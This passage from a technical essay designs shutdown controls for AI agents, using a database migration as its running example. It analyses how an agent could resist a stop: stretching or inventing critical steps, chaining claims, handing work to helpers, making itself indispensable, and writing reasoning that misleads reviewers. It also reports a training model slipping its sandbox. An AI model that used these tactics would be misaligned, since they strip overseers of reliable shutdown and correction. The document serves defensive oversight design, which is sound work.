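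For the migration, a list would include changing the shared database entry but not the copying. But if the harness relies on the agent to announce that the change has begun, the list only limits which steps the agent can name. The agent could still announce the change ten minutes before it starts.

Measuring the state of the system solves this. The harness carries out the agent's actions, so it sends the change to the shared entry and can record when it sent the change and when the confirmation came back. A stop request that arrives between those two moments waits for the confirmation, and a request at any other time takes effect at once. This rule does not depend on the agent's judgment, and it covers the four seconds that the engineer identified as dangerous.

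A separate model could judge steps that nobody foresaw when writing the list, such as the one involving the payment provider. But it would need several seconds to read the logs, and a four-second step would be over by then. A person would take even longer, so both are more useful before a step begins. The agent can submit a planned step and explain why an interruption would do harm, and the model or person can add the step to the list or send it back for redesign. The harness then enforces that decision without delay.

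Human judgment also gets worse under pressure. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that reviews lose quality when approval requests are too frequent or too hurried, and a request that arrives during a half-finished switchover would be especially hurried. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, in submissions to the US government, both identified approval fatigue as a central weakness, because people who see many prompts start to approve them without looking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as a limited resource and considers when to use it. In the migration, a designer would probably use it on unfamiliar steps during planning, and on any claim that would delay a stop for more than a few seconds.

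The Singapore Consensus also recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which the model reads results and decides what to do next. The surrounding system should control these mechanisms. Monitoring should also run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports about itself.

The document gives examples of the principle in use. In a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't tamper with. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the back key or the function that ends a process.

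The principle concerns the stop mechanism, so extending it to judgments about critical steps is an inference, though it seems sound. A company could install a kill switch that the agent can't touch, then program it to wait whenever the agent reports a critical step. The decision about when the switch works would then still be inside the agent's reasoning loop. However, the Consensus records what experts and companies agree on, and it doesn't measure whether outside judges make fewer mistakes than agents do.

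### Claims that an outside judge verifies

An outside judge can still use what the agent knows. The agent can claim that a step is critical, and the claim can take effect only after the judge has checked it.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies this arrangement in a general model of delegation. In one application, a company's headquarters lets a division manager decide how much to invest. The manager knows more about the projects but wants to spend more than headquarters would. Headquarters can pay for an audit to learn the truth. If audits are worth using at all and are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager can spend freely up to a limit and can ask for an audit to exceed it. After the audit, the manager may spend the amount the facts justify.

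Similar rules exist in practice. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how world trade rules let governments set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but require them to verify their circumstances before exceeding it. Halac and Yared give the example of Germany's limit on public borrowing. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limit if the economy was out of balance. The newer clause requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament must approve its use along with a plan for repaying the extra debt. The requirement that the emergency be outside the government's control is relevant to agents too, because it rules out emergencies that the claimant created.

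For a stop exception, the allowance is measured in seconds instead of money. The agent might get five seconds after any stop request to finish what it is doing, and have to pass a check to get more. Halac and Yared proved that auditing every case is never the best rule, however little audits cost. An example with invented figures shows why some claims aren't worth checking. Suppose a check takes $400 of an engineer's time. An agent that is overloading a server at a cost of $50 a second can do $250 of damage in five seconds, so the check costs more than the most damage a lie could do. If the engineer suspects a data leak that costs $1,000 a second, five unchecked seconds could cost $5,000, and the unchecked allowance should be shorter or zero.

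Halac and Yared describe an agent that always wants more time as having extreme bias. In their model, such an agent uses the whole free allowance every time, whether or not it needs it, so flexibility below the limit has no value. A designer should therefore set the allowance as if the agent will use all of it on every stop.

When the agent is less biased and audits take more resources, the principal may do better to audit only middling requests and let the largest through unchecked. That would be an alarming way to handle stop requests, and it requires a principal who can commit in advance to outcomes that will look wasteful later. Halac and Yared show that without this ability to commit, the threshold with an escape clause is the best rule whenever audits are worth using. An engineer who can cut the power at any time probably can't make such a commitment.

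Their model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth and that the principal can punish anyone it catches. They expect the results to hold if audits are accurate enough, but note that very inaccurate ones would amount to burning money. A company can't fine a software agent, but it can stop the agent at once and reject its later claims. Before the agent starts work, the company should also decide what happens if the check doesn't finish in time, by comparing the harm from letting the step finish with the harm from interrupting it.

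### Evidence that comes from the agent

Much of what an outside judge sees about a step may come from the agent. If the agent writes "moving live orders, do not interrupt" in a log and a second model reads it, the second model may do little more than repeat the agent's opinion. This is a serious objection to using a separate model, and it also applies to a human who reads the agent's summary.

The answer depends on the kind of evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into those where information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie about it, and those where it is cheap talk. A designer can make the case for a stop exception more verifiable by basing it on evidence that the agent can't write. The harness's record of when it sent a command qualifies. So does a count of open transactions, if the harness reads it directly from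 the database with a password that the agent doesn't have. The agent's progress messages, its plan and any file it can edit remain cheap talk.

Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic research finding that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match how it reached its answer. It also describes work at Google DeepMind, where researchers anticipate attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers who trust automated systems too readily. A human judge should therefore see the measurements first, with the agent's explanation marked as a claim.

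An agent can still withhold evidence. It might truthfully report that the old database is closed to new orders but leave out that a script could reopen it in two seconds. If the judge treats missing evidence as a reason to reject a claim, an agent gains nothing by omitting facts that support its claim. To catch omitted facts that count against the claim, the judge needs its own list of questions, including whether the step can be safely undone. With a judge this strict, an honest agent will sometimes lose a valid claim because nobody arranged to measure the danger, and the company will then have to repair an interrupted step.

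Perfect measurements would answer only part of the objection. If the agent deliberately creates a critical step, a judge that looks only at the system's present state will approve the claim, so this problem needs a separate remedy.

### Agents trained to put obedience first

One proposal is to build obedience into the agent so firmly that its own judgment becomes safe to trust. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects and do its task. The weights on these goals are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience or a lie. Nayebi proved that in a one-step game adapted from Garber and colleagues, such an agent always waits for the human, whatever it has observed, and sends only true messages.

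This agent would do well in the File Deletion Game. After satisfying its first four goals, it would still prefer a better result, so it should report which code it has and wait, giving the human a payoff of 2. It would also gain nothing by falsely claiming that a step is critical. If training could reliably produce such an agent, there would be much less need for an outside judge.

However, obeying a stop request isn't always beneficial. To show that the human is better off on average, Nayebi needs two further conditions from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). Vigilance means that the human orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be expected to do worse than stopping. Caution means that an immediate shutdown would do no net harm on average. Caution fails by definition in the middle of a critical step such as the switchover. The theorem still implies that the agent obeys then,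 but not that obeying leaves the human better off on average.

A perfectly obedient agent would therefore stop during the four dangerous seconds if an engineer asked it to. Its obedience makes its claims more trustworthy, but an abrupt stop would still be unsafe, so somebody has to decide whether the stop should take effect at that moment. The engineer could make that decision instead of the agent by ordering "stop after the switchover", or the harness could make it by holding the request until the shared entry is confirmed.

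Carey and Everitt also found that an agent can follow every shutdown order, make sure that its overseer is well informed, and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause serious harm, a sensible person won't give the order. This is close to manufacturing a critical step, except that the agent never has to claim that the step is critical. Their caution condition rules this out by requiring that people can always shut the agent down without harm. They proved that obedience, vigilance and caution together guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average. For a designer, caution means arranging the work so that few moments are critical.

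Long tasks cause a further difficulty. Nayebi's second theorem covers agents that learn the five goals imperfectly and act over many rounds. It puts an upper limit on the chance that such an agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. In the 2025 version, the stated conditions can all hold only if the agent values a reward one round away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An agent that impatient would be a poor choice for a long migration. If the agent values the later reward at a tenth, the limit includes a factor that grows to 111 after three rounds and about 1.1 billion after ten. Unless the training error is minuscule, the limit then exceeds 100% and gives no assurance. The theorem doesn't cover more patient agents, but this doesn't show that they would misbehave.

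Checking a finished agent is difficult too. Nayebi proved that no program can determine, for every possible agent and setting, whether the agent will ever break these rules. This matters most if an attacker may have altered the agent. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is still feasible. Nayebi also acknowledges that the proposed measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents that use tools for hours will, he says, need richer training data.

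Training for obedience is still worth doing because it lowers the chance that an agent has a large private bonus. If it cut that chance from 10% to 2%, discretion would be worthwhile in the File Deletion Game at a crash cost of 50, though still not at 500. But the company would have to know that the chance was 2%, and check again each time it changed the model. A harness that checks the shared entry itself can determine whether the switchover is in its dangerous phase without any information about the agent's motives.

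## Limiting how long one critical step may last

The harness can time the four-second change to the shared entry because it sends the command and receives the confirmation. Many steps have no such clear beginning and end. At a company that has not redesigned its switchover, the whole 90-second process needs protection, and its length depends partly on how the agent works, so an agent trying to keep running can prolong it.

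### Four ways to stretch a step

The simplest way for an agent to prolong a critical step is to work slowly. It might pause longer between commands or re-read results it already has. The harness can detect this if it records the time spent waiting for the database separately from the time spent waiting for the agent. If the database responds as fast as it did in rehearsals but the agent takes three times as long to send each command, the delay comes from the agent's side. The cause may still be innocent, such as a busy server at the company that runs the model.

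The agent can also prolong the step by adding work it doesn't need, such as rebuilding a search index while the applications are changing over. Signs of this are a command that never occurred in rehearsals, or one that reaches a system other than the two databases and nine applications. But an unusual fault can also require an unusual command, so a reviewer has to check what the command did.

An agent can also prolong a critical step by declaring its end late. The harness's log then shows a gap between the last command that changed anything and the announcement that the step is over. Interrupting a check that only reads data does no harm, so even a careful agent that wants to check the new server can give up its protection from shutdown first.

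The slowest form to emerge is a gradual widening of what the agent counts as critical. In its first migration, the agent protects only the 90-second switchover, which is under 4% of a 41.5-minute job. A few migrations later it also protects the last five minutes of copying, then the last ten, each time with a plausible reason. No single run looks odd, so the sign to look for is a protected share that rises from one migration to the next while the job stays the same. The engineer can then interrupt the newly protected parts in a test to find out whether doing so is dangerous.

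An engineer waiting for an agent to stop has little time to interpret all these signs. But every way of stretching a critical step takes time, so a time limit caps the delay whatever the reason for it.

### Grace periods

A grace period is the fixed time between a stop request and a forced stop. Kubernetes, which companies use to run programs across many servers, applies one whenever it shuts down a pod, its name for a group of programs that run together. In the sequence Raveendran (2024) describes, Kubernetes first runs a clean-up command, if the developer has supplied one, and then sends the program a signal to finish. If the program is still running when the grace period ends, Kubernetes sends SIGKILL, a signal no program can ignore. The default grace period is 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*.

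A program can't lengthen this period by adding clean-up work, because the countdown runs in parallel with the clean-up command, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*. If the command is still running when time is up, Kubernetes extends the period once, by two seconds, according to GoLinuxCloud's *Delete a Stuck or Terminating Kubernetes Pod*. If the program could request extensions repeatedly, it could keep postponing the end of the period.

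Server operators can also override the grace period a developer chose. A grace period given with the deletion command replaces the one in the pod's settings, as Katz (2024) notes. When Kubernetes removes pods because a server is short of resources, it may ignore the pod's setting. ahmet.im's *kubernetes evictions* explains that a "soft" eviction caps the period at a preset value, and a "hard" one ends the pod immediately.

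But an agent that could edit its own pod's settings might raise the limit to an hour. The designer therefore has to store the limit where the agent can't change it and measure the time with a clock outside the agent.

systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, offers both limited and unlimited delays. A program can take a "delay" lock to hold up a shutdown while it saves its data. systemd then waits until the program releases the lock or a maximum time passes, which is five seconds by default. A "block" lock has no maximum and lasts until the program releases it, although a user with sufficient privileges can override it. A self-declared stop exception without a time limit works like a block lock, and adding a limit turns it into something like a delay lock.

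Motor drives have a similar time limit in Safe Stop 1, a function defined in the standard IEC 61800-5-2. In its time-controlled version, the drive starts braking the motor and, after a set delay, cuts the power that turns it, even if the motor is still moving. The engineer has to find out beforehand how long braking takes under the heaviest load, because a motor that loses power too early may coast.

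Kubernetes starts its clock at the stop request. For a critical step, starting the clock when the step begins is better, because any stretching of the step before the stop request then counts toward the limit. Suppose the limit is 120 seconds and a stop request arrives 80 seconds into the step. A clock that started with the step leaves the agent 40 seconds, while one that started with the request leaves it 120. The harness should also run a clock from the stop request as a backstop, in case it misjudged when the step began, and should not allow new critical steps after that request.

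If nobody has ordered a stop by the time the 120 seconds run out, the agent loses only its protection. It can carry on with a slow switchover, but any later stop request takes effect at once.

### Setting the limit from rehearsals

Measured durations are a better basis for the limit than the agent's own estimate. Suppose the engineer rehearses the switchover 200 times on a copy of the data. The median time is 90 seconds, and the slowest is 116. A limit of 120 seconds would not have interrupted any of these rehearsals, and an agent that prolonged a typical switchover could delay shutdown by at most 30 seconds.

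Two hundred rehearsals can't prove that a switchover never takes more than 120 seconds. If 1.5% of switchovers took longer than that, a series of 200 would still include none of the slow ones about one time in 20. Rehearsals on an idle system can also underestimate how long a switchover takes. An overloaded server slows the switchover and is also a reason to order a stop, so stop requests will tend to arrive during slow switchovers. The engineer should therefore rehearse under heavy load too.

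An agent that works slowly in rehearsal gets a longer limit in every later run. The engineer can check for this by timing a fixed script that issues the same commands. If the script takes 70 seconds and the agent takes 90, the engineer can look at what the agent does with the extra 20. The engineer should repeat the measurements whenever the company changes the model or the amount of data grows substantially.

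Any limit involves a dilemma. A limit long enough never to cut a genuine switchover leaves room for stretching, and a tighter one will sometimes split the orders between two databases, which is the harm the exception exists to prevent. To compare these risks, take the earlier figures of $20,000 for a repair and $50 a second for an overloaded server, and suppose that 24 of the 200 rehearsals took longer than 100 seconds. For stop requests that arrive during a switchover, the costs are then:

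| Limit in seconds | Rehearsals over the limit | Average repair cost with an honest agent | Seconds an agent can gain by stretching | Damage in those seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 of 200 | $2,400 | 10 | $500 |
| 110 | 2 of 200 | $200 | 20 | $1,000 |
| 120 | 0 of 200 | $0 | 30 | $1,500 |
| 300 | 0 of 200 | $0 | 210 | $10,500 |

Lowering the limit from 120 to 110 seconds saves $500 when the agent stretches and costs an average of $200 when it doesn't, so the change is worthwhile if the agent stretches in more than about 29% of cases. Lowering it again to 100 seconds saves another $500 but costs $2,200, so the second change is worthwhile only if the agent stretches in more than about 81% of cases.

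Raising the limit to 300 seconds would have saved nothing in the rehearsals. Even if 1.5% of honest switchovers overran 120 seconds, the higher limit would save an average of $300 in repairs, while an agent that stretches the step would do an extra $9,000 of damage. The higher limit would be better only if the agent stretched the step in fewer than about 3% of cases. A limit slightly above the slowest rehearsal is therefore a reasonable starting point. An agent that stretches the step will then tend to finish just under the limit, and monitoring can look for that pattern.

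These figures are for an ordinary stop. For the suspected data leak, 120 seconds would be far too long, so no single limit suits both situations. The person who orders the stop could choose the grace period, as in Kubernetes. An ordinary stop would allow up to 120 seconds, and an urgent one would allow none. The agent would have no influence over which kind it receives.

### Preparing for steps that the limit cuts

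A forced stop will eventually interrupt a genuine switchover. According to the Kubernetes documentation, forced deletion can disrupt some programs, and stopping when only some applications have moved is a bad case of this. The company therefore needs a recovery procedure that works without the agent.

The procedure should first close both databases to new orders so that the split doesn't grow. A script then checks which of the nine applications have moved. The engineer should decide in advance whether the script reverses or completes the switchover from each state, for example returning to the old database if fewer than five have moved and continuing to the new one otherwise. In either case some orders will be in the wrong database and the script must copy them across, so the harness should start recording where each order goes when the switchover begins. A person can then compare the totals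 before reopening the shop.

The engineer should also rehearse this by forcing a stop during some of the test switchovers and timing the recovery. Good preparation makes the dilemma much less severe. If it cuts the repair cost from $20,000 to $2,000, lowering the limit from 110 to 100 seconds becomes worthwhile when the agent stretches the step in more than about 31% of cases, instead of 81%.

### Whether a forced stop really stops the agent

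A forced stop takes time to work, and the designer has to add that time to the limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around its models, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. In November 2026 the company introduced Control Room, a central system that stops model work on its research computers.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, every job receives an identifier, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. Once someone has ended a job, the software refuses all further requests from that job. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order because the software stores recent authorisations for a while to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

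These 35 seconds are a technical delay and aren't meant to give a job time to finish. A company with a similar delay and a 120-second limit would still have to plan for up to 155 seconds, and it couldn't use such a mechanism to enforce a limit of a few seconds.

OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. A job whose code ignores a stop request still loses access to the model. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output for every job it covers. An outage in a safeguard like this would force an agent to stop even in the middle of a switchover, which is another reason to have the recovery procedure ready.

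The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system gives the order to stop. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training used a gap in its isolated environment to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, people were unsure whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A tight limit on critical steps does little to shorten a delay like that.

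CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the process around the model can keep running after Control Room has ended the job, although it gets no more output from the model. As Perez warned, commands already issued can still take effect.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, investigated how well agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses, prevent this. Khan listed four conditions that people reasonably expect a stop to meet. First, none of the run's controlled actions takes effect while someone is deciding whether to approve an action. Second, a rejected action never takes effect. Third, each action takes effect at most once after a paused run resumes. Fourth, no further action from a run takes effect once the framework reports a cancellation or timeout. Khan judged each condition at the commit point, when an action takes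 effect, such as the moment a mail server accepts an email, because an agent may go on computing after a stop without affecting anything outside.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. None met all four conditions. Khan used small test programs with no AI model in them, so the failures come from the frameworks and aren't evidence about any model's goals.

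The fourth condition matters most for a grace period. Khan found cases in all six frameworks where an action took effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. In three frameworks, an action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect, so the caller waited past the deadline. Safe designs are possible, since LlamaIndex passed the timeout test and the OpenAI kit either cancelled cleanly or rejected a configuration it could not stop safely.

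In all five frameworks that can ask a person for approval before an action, an action could take effect while the person was still deciding. Both versions of LangGraph could also carry out an action twice after a pause. In the database migration, that might mean charging a customer's card again during recovery.

Khan then tested the approval failure with four real models on tasks chosen to bring it out. An action took effect too early in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the models mostly avoided the problem by acting on one thing at a time. Khan gives no rate for real deployments but collected 13 public reports of related failures that users had met, including one of a LlamaIndex program that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

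Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records finished work so that programs can continue after a crash. Temporal did not repeat actions after a restart, but actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout.

The repair, which Khan calls SoundGate, is a gate outside the framework that must release every action before it affects the outside world. The gate holds an action until someone decides on it, refuses it permanently after a rejection, and refuses a second copy of an action it has already released. It also refuses everything from a cancelled run, though part of the agent may keep computing. The gate blocked every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks, and when Khan repeated the 1,200 model runs with the gate, none produced an early action. The gate added about a millisecond to each write.

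When the migration's 120 seconds expire, the harness could cancel the agent's run at the gate. The recovery script could then check the gate's record to see which commands the gate had released. The script would need its own run identifier, because otherwise the gate would block its commands along with the agent's.

This protection works only if every action passes through the gate, and a tool that a developer forgets to connect would bypass it. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block all network traffic except to the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly when it tries to reach another system. The gate can't recall an action it has already released. For example, if a forced stop happens while a payment request is waiting for the bank's reply, the outcome remains uncertain until someone checks with the bank.

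### Restricting what the agent does in the time it has

Even a perfectly enforced limit controls only how long the step lasts. In 120 seconds, an agent could copy the customer table to another server, delete the backups or schedule a job for the next morning. The designer therefore also has to list the actions permitted during the step.

During the switchover, the agent may read both databases, copy the remaining orders from the old one to the new one, change the database address in each of the nine applications, and open the new database. The harness refuses everything else during the step. The list of permitted actions should also name their targets, because without a fixed destination the agent could copy the orders anywhere. It should leave out anything that starts work for later, including scheduled jobs and new agents, because the effects would continue after the stop.

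Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that existing authorisation software usually checks one request at a time and either allows or denies it. The proposed architecture adds six other responses, including narrowing an agent's permissions, deferring an action and rolling one back. Narrowing suits a protected step well. When the step begins, the harness suspends every permission not on the list. Permissions in Tallam's design can also expire, so those for the switchover could expire when the 120 seconds are up, even if nobody withdraws them.

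Tallam also warns that actions which are harmless individually can add up to something nobody authorised. For example, the list allows an agent to change an application's address, but the agent could switch the same application back and forth until its time ran out. The list should therefore also set the order of the actions and how often each may occur. Tallam's prototype makes each decision in a few microseconds, so these checks need not slow the switchover. However, Tallam has not yet tested the full architecture on a live agent benchmark.

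A list like this stops the agent from prolonging the step with unrelated work, though the agent can still work slowly until the time limit. The company loses some flexibility, because the recovery procedure has to take over whenever a repair needs a command that is not on the list. If the list fixes every action, target and repetition, the agent contributes little that an ordinary script couldn't, so the designer should consider using a script for the whole step.

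## Limiting a series of critical steps

A time limit on each critical step does not limit how many steps an agent can take. Suppose the company has twenty databases to move. Each switchover takes 90 seconds, which is within the 120-second limit, and five seconds pass between switchovers. The switchovers take 1,800 seconds and the 19 gaps another 95, so the series lasts 1,895 seconds, or nearly 32 minutes.

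In principle the engineer could stop the agent during a gap, but this depends on how the harness handles a stop request that arrives during a switchover. Some software rejects such requests, as Linux normally does while a program holds a block lock on shutdown, according to systemd's *Inhibitor Locks*. If the harness does the same, an engineer who presses stop at a random moment in the series has about a one in 20 chance of hitting a gap. A harness that keeps the request but checks only once a minute whether the agent is free will usually miss the gaps too.

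The authorisation software that Tallam criticises, which judges each request without remembering earlier ones, would approve the twentieth switchover as readily as the first.

An agent can get the same delay from a single step by renewing its claim whenever the limit approaches. Several agents can also cause the delay together. If one agent claims seconds 0 to 90, another claims seconds 80 to 170 and a third claims seconds 160 to 250, each has made one claim within the limit. But a harness that waits until no agent is in a critical step has to wait 250 seconds, and longer if the first agent starts another step before the third finishes.

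### Renewing one claim

Software engineers allow renewals because a fixed limit kills programs that are slow but working along with those that have hung. The systemd manual describes a way to tell them apart. A service normally has a set time to stop before systemd kills it, but a service that reports its own status can extend that time by sending a message. The first message must arrive before the original limit passes, and each later one before the previous extension ends. A hung program sends no message, so systemd kills it when its time runs out.

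The manual gives no maximum for these extensions, so a program that keeps sending messages can apparently delay its shutdown indefinitely. The same messages also extend any limit on the service's total running time. A designer who runs an agent as a systemd service therefore needs another timer that the agent's messages can't extend.

The stop timeout described in the manual has the same weakness as the 120-second limit. If an administrator lists several clean-up commands for a service, the timeout applies to each command separately. Twenty 90-second commands would each stay within a 120-second limit but take half an hour in total. This is less worrying than an agent's chain of critical steps, because the administrator writes the list beforehand.

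Amazon's cloud service, AWS, caps how long a customer can delay a server's termination. *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling lifecycle hooks* describes how a customer can hold a virtual server in a waiting state before AWS terminates it, for example to download its logs. The wait times out after an hour by default. A "heartbeat" message extends it by the length of the timeout, according to AWS's *RecordLifecycleActionHeartbeat*. The total wait can't exceed 48 hours or 100 times the timeout, whichever is shorter.

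With a timeout of 120 seconds, that cap would be 200 minutes. An agent overloading a server, costing $50 a second, would do $600,000 of damage in that time, compared with a repair cost of $20,000. The cap on an agent's extensions should therefore be based on the harm it could do while running, and for an ordinary stop the simplest cap is zero.

Other features of the AWS design are more useful here. A hook can return "continue" or "abandon", but if the server is terminating, either result lets the termination proceed, and by default so does a failure to respond in time. The hook can therefore delay the termination but can't prevent it. It can't even delay the termination of a spot instance, a kind of server that AWS can reclaim at two minutes' notice when it runs short of capacity. An urgent stop likewise can't be delayed, because its grace period is zero.

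### Keeping the first stop request in force

To break a chain, the harness has to keep the first stop request in force until the agent has stopped or the engineer withdraws the request. Suppose the engineer presses stop 30 seconds into the seventh switchover. The harness records the time of the request where the agent can't change it. The seventh switchover continues because it began before the request. When it ends 60 seconds later, the harness cancels the run. If the agent tries to begin the eighth switchover before the harness cancels the run, the harness finds the pending request and refuses the switchover's first command.

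The delay is longest when the request arrives just as a switchover begins. It is then 90 seconds, however many databases remain, or up to the switchover's limit of 120 seconds if the agent prolongs the switchover. The rule does not stop an agent from making sure that a critical step is already under way when a request arrives, and preventing that requires a different remedy.

The clock for the delay starts at the first request. If it restarted every time the engineer pressed the button, pressing it again would give the agent more time. A second request may shorten the delay by making the stop urgent, but should never lengthen it.

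systemd has worked much like this since a change by one of its developers, Lennart Poettering. Poettering (2013), in *TODO src/login*, made systemd refuse any new lock against a shutdown that is already pending. It also refuses a second shutdown request while the first is in progress, so nobody can reset the clock. The maximum delay for locks runs from the time that systemd recorded for the first request.

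The purpose was to keep programs from relying on a lock when the machine may go down at any moment, as a comment in the code explains, rather than to prevent abuse. Six years later, Poettering (2019), in *Failed to inhibit*, gave the same reason to a user whose scheduled job could not get a lock because it ran just as the computer woke, before the sleep operation had quite finished. Poettering suggested changing the locking tool to wait for the pending operation to finish. An agent could have the same problem if the harness is slow to clear a stop request that the engineer has withdrawn.

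When the harness refuses to protect a step, it must also refuse the step itself. In this respect a designer should not copy systemd, whose documentation advises a program that can't get a lock to carry on without it. That is sensible for a word processor, but an agent that followed this advice would begin the eighth switchover unprotected, and the harness would then cut it off halfway.

The harness must also check for a stop request and start a step in one indivisible operation. If it checks first and sends the opening command a tenth of a second later, a request can arrive in between, and the agent gets one more step.

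The record must also cover every agent on the job. Otherwise an agent could hand the eighth switchover to a helper that nobody has told to stop. In Tallam's architecture, a helper may do only what every agent above it in the chain of delegation may do, so if the harness withdraws the first agent's permission to begin critical steps, its helpers lose it too.

### How real-time systems limit the wait

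Designers of real-time systems, in which tasks have deadlines, faced a similar problem decades ago. An urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one, except where they share data. Before a task uses shared data, it takes a lock, and any other task that needs the same data has to wait until the lock is released. Programmers call the work done while holding the lock a critical section. An urgent task waits for a lock much as an engineer waits for a switchover to end.

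*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) describes a problem that can arise with three tasks. The least urgent task takes a lock that the most urgent one needs. The middle task, which doesn't use that lock, then interrupts the least urgent one, so the most urgent task waits for both, possibly for a very long time. Under basic priority inheritance, a task that holds up a more urgent one temporarily takes on the more urgent task's priority, so the middle task can no longer interrupt it.

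This still allows what Sha and colleagues called chained blocking. Suppose the most urgent task will need two locks, A and B. The least urgent task takes A, and the middle task interrupts it and takes B. When the most urgent task starts, it has to wait for both critical sections to finish. In general, it may have to wait for one critical section per less urgent task or one per lock, whichever is fewer. Twenty less urgent tasks that each hold a different lock for 90 seconds could therefore delay the most urgent task by 1,800 seconds.

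The priority ceiling protocol prevents the chain from forming. The designer gives each lock a ceiling, which is the priority of the most urgent task that may ever use it. A task may enter a new critical section only if its priority is higher than the ceiling of every lock that other tasks hold. In the example, the most urgent task may use A, so A's ceiling equals that task's priority. The middle task ranks below this ceiling, so the system refuses it lock B even though B is free. When the most urgent task starts, it waits only for A.

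Sha and colleagues proved that, under this protocol, a task waits for at most one critical section of a less urgent task, and that tasks can't deadlock, each waiting forever for another. The protocol also causes some unnecessary waiting, because it may refuse a free lock even if no urgent task turns up.

The result assumes that all tasks share one processor and that each releases its locks by the time it finishes. To set the ceilings, the designer must also know beforehand which tasks may use which locks. *The Priority Ceiling Protocol*, a set of lecture slides, lists the restrictions on each task: it may use only locks from a fixed set known in advance, may hold each for only a bounded time, and must release them all between runs.

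An agent that invents critical steps as it works violates the assumption that they are known in advance. The harness can restore that assumption by protecting only steps that somebody approved before the work began. Each step still needs a time limit, because the theorem limits the number of critical sections but not their length, and a single section that never ended would satisfy it.

The model of Sha and colleagues has a single processor, which makes a larger difference. In that model, a less urgent task can delay a more urgent one only if it was already in a critical section when the urgent task started. Otherwise, the urgent task takes over the processor and nothing else can begin. Agents on separate machines don't lose their processor when an engineer presses stop, so the harness needs an explicit rule against starting new critical steps.

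On separate machines, three switchovers that are under way at once can finish in parallel, so the engineer waits only for the slowest. The waits add up only if one switchover has to wait for another, for example because both write to the same billing system. For such steps the designer can use the ceiling rule. A stop request outranks every agent and has to wait for any critical step, so every step gets the highest ceiling, and only one agent at a time may be in a critical step. Applying this rule to twenty independent databases would be wasteful, because switching them over one at a time would take half an hour instead of 90 seconds.

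Sha and colleagues also considered an urgent task that pauses partway, perhaps to wait for a disk. Each pause lets less urgent tasks start new critical sections, so a task that pauses n times may have to wait for up to n + 1 of them. An engineer who retries a failed request a minute later is in a similar position. After 19 failed attempts, the engineer could have waited for 20 switchovers, but would wait for only one if the request stayed in force.

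### Steps that depend on each other

The rule against new critical steps can cause harm if two steps need to be completed together. Suppose the new customer database uses new customer numbers, and the billing system can't read them until the agent has switched it over too. If a stop takes effect between the two switchovers, the company sends out wrong invoices until somebody repairs the data.

By definition, these two switchovers form a single critical step. The agent or the engineer should declare them as one step before the work starts, and an outside judge should approve that step with one time limit. If the slowest rehearsal of the pair takes 205 seconds, the limit might be 210 seconds, instead of the 240 that two separate limits would allow together.

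Before approving the pair, the engineer can test the dependence by stopping a rehearsal between the two switchovers and leaving the system alone for an hour. If nothing goes wrong, the switchovers are separate steps. If the invoices go wrong, the engineer may still be able to remove the dependence. A table that translates old customer numbers into new ones would let billing work with either database, so it would be safe to stop between the switchovers.

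An agent could propose all twenty switchovers as one dependent step. The judge would then see a request for half an hour of protection in time to refuse it. In the earlier cost comparison, at $50 a second and a repair cost of $20,000, finishing a step costs more than cutting it short whenever over 400 seconds remain. Unless the repair would also cost more, protection for a combined step longer than 400 seconds should not begin at its first second, even if all its parts depend on each other.

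Steps can also overlap without forming a declared unit, as when an agent begins the billing switchover ten seconds before the customer switchover ends. Sha and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that critical sections are properly nested, meaning that two sections of the same task either don't overlap or one lies entirely inside the other. A harness can enforce the same condition by letting an agent begin an approved inner step within the outer step's time limit and refusing any step that would outlast the one in which it began.

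Sometimes the agent discovers a dependence only after the first switchover, when a stop request is already pending. The harness should still refuse the second switchover and start the recovery procedure. The engineer who ordered the stop can allow that one step by name, after weighing it against the reason for the stop. If the engineer doesn't allow it, the company has to pay for the repair.

### Quotas of claims over many tasks

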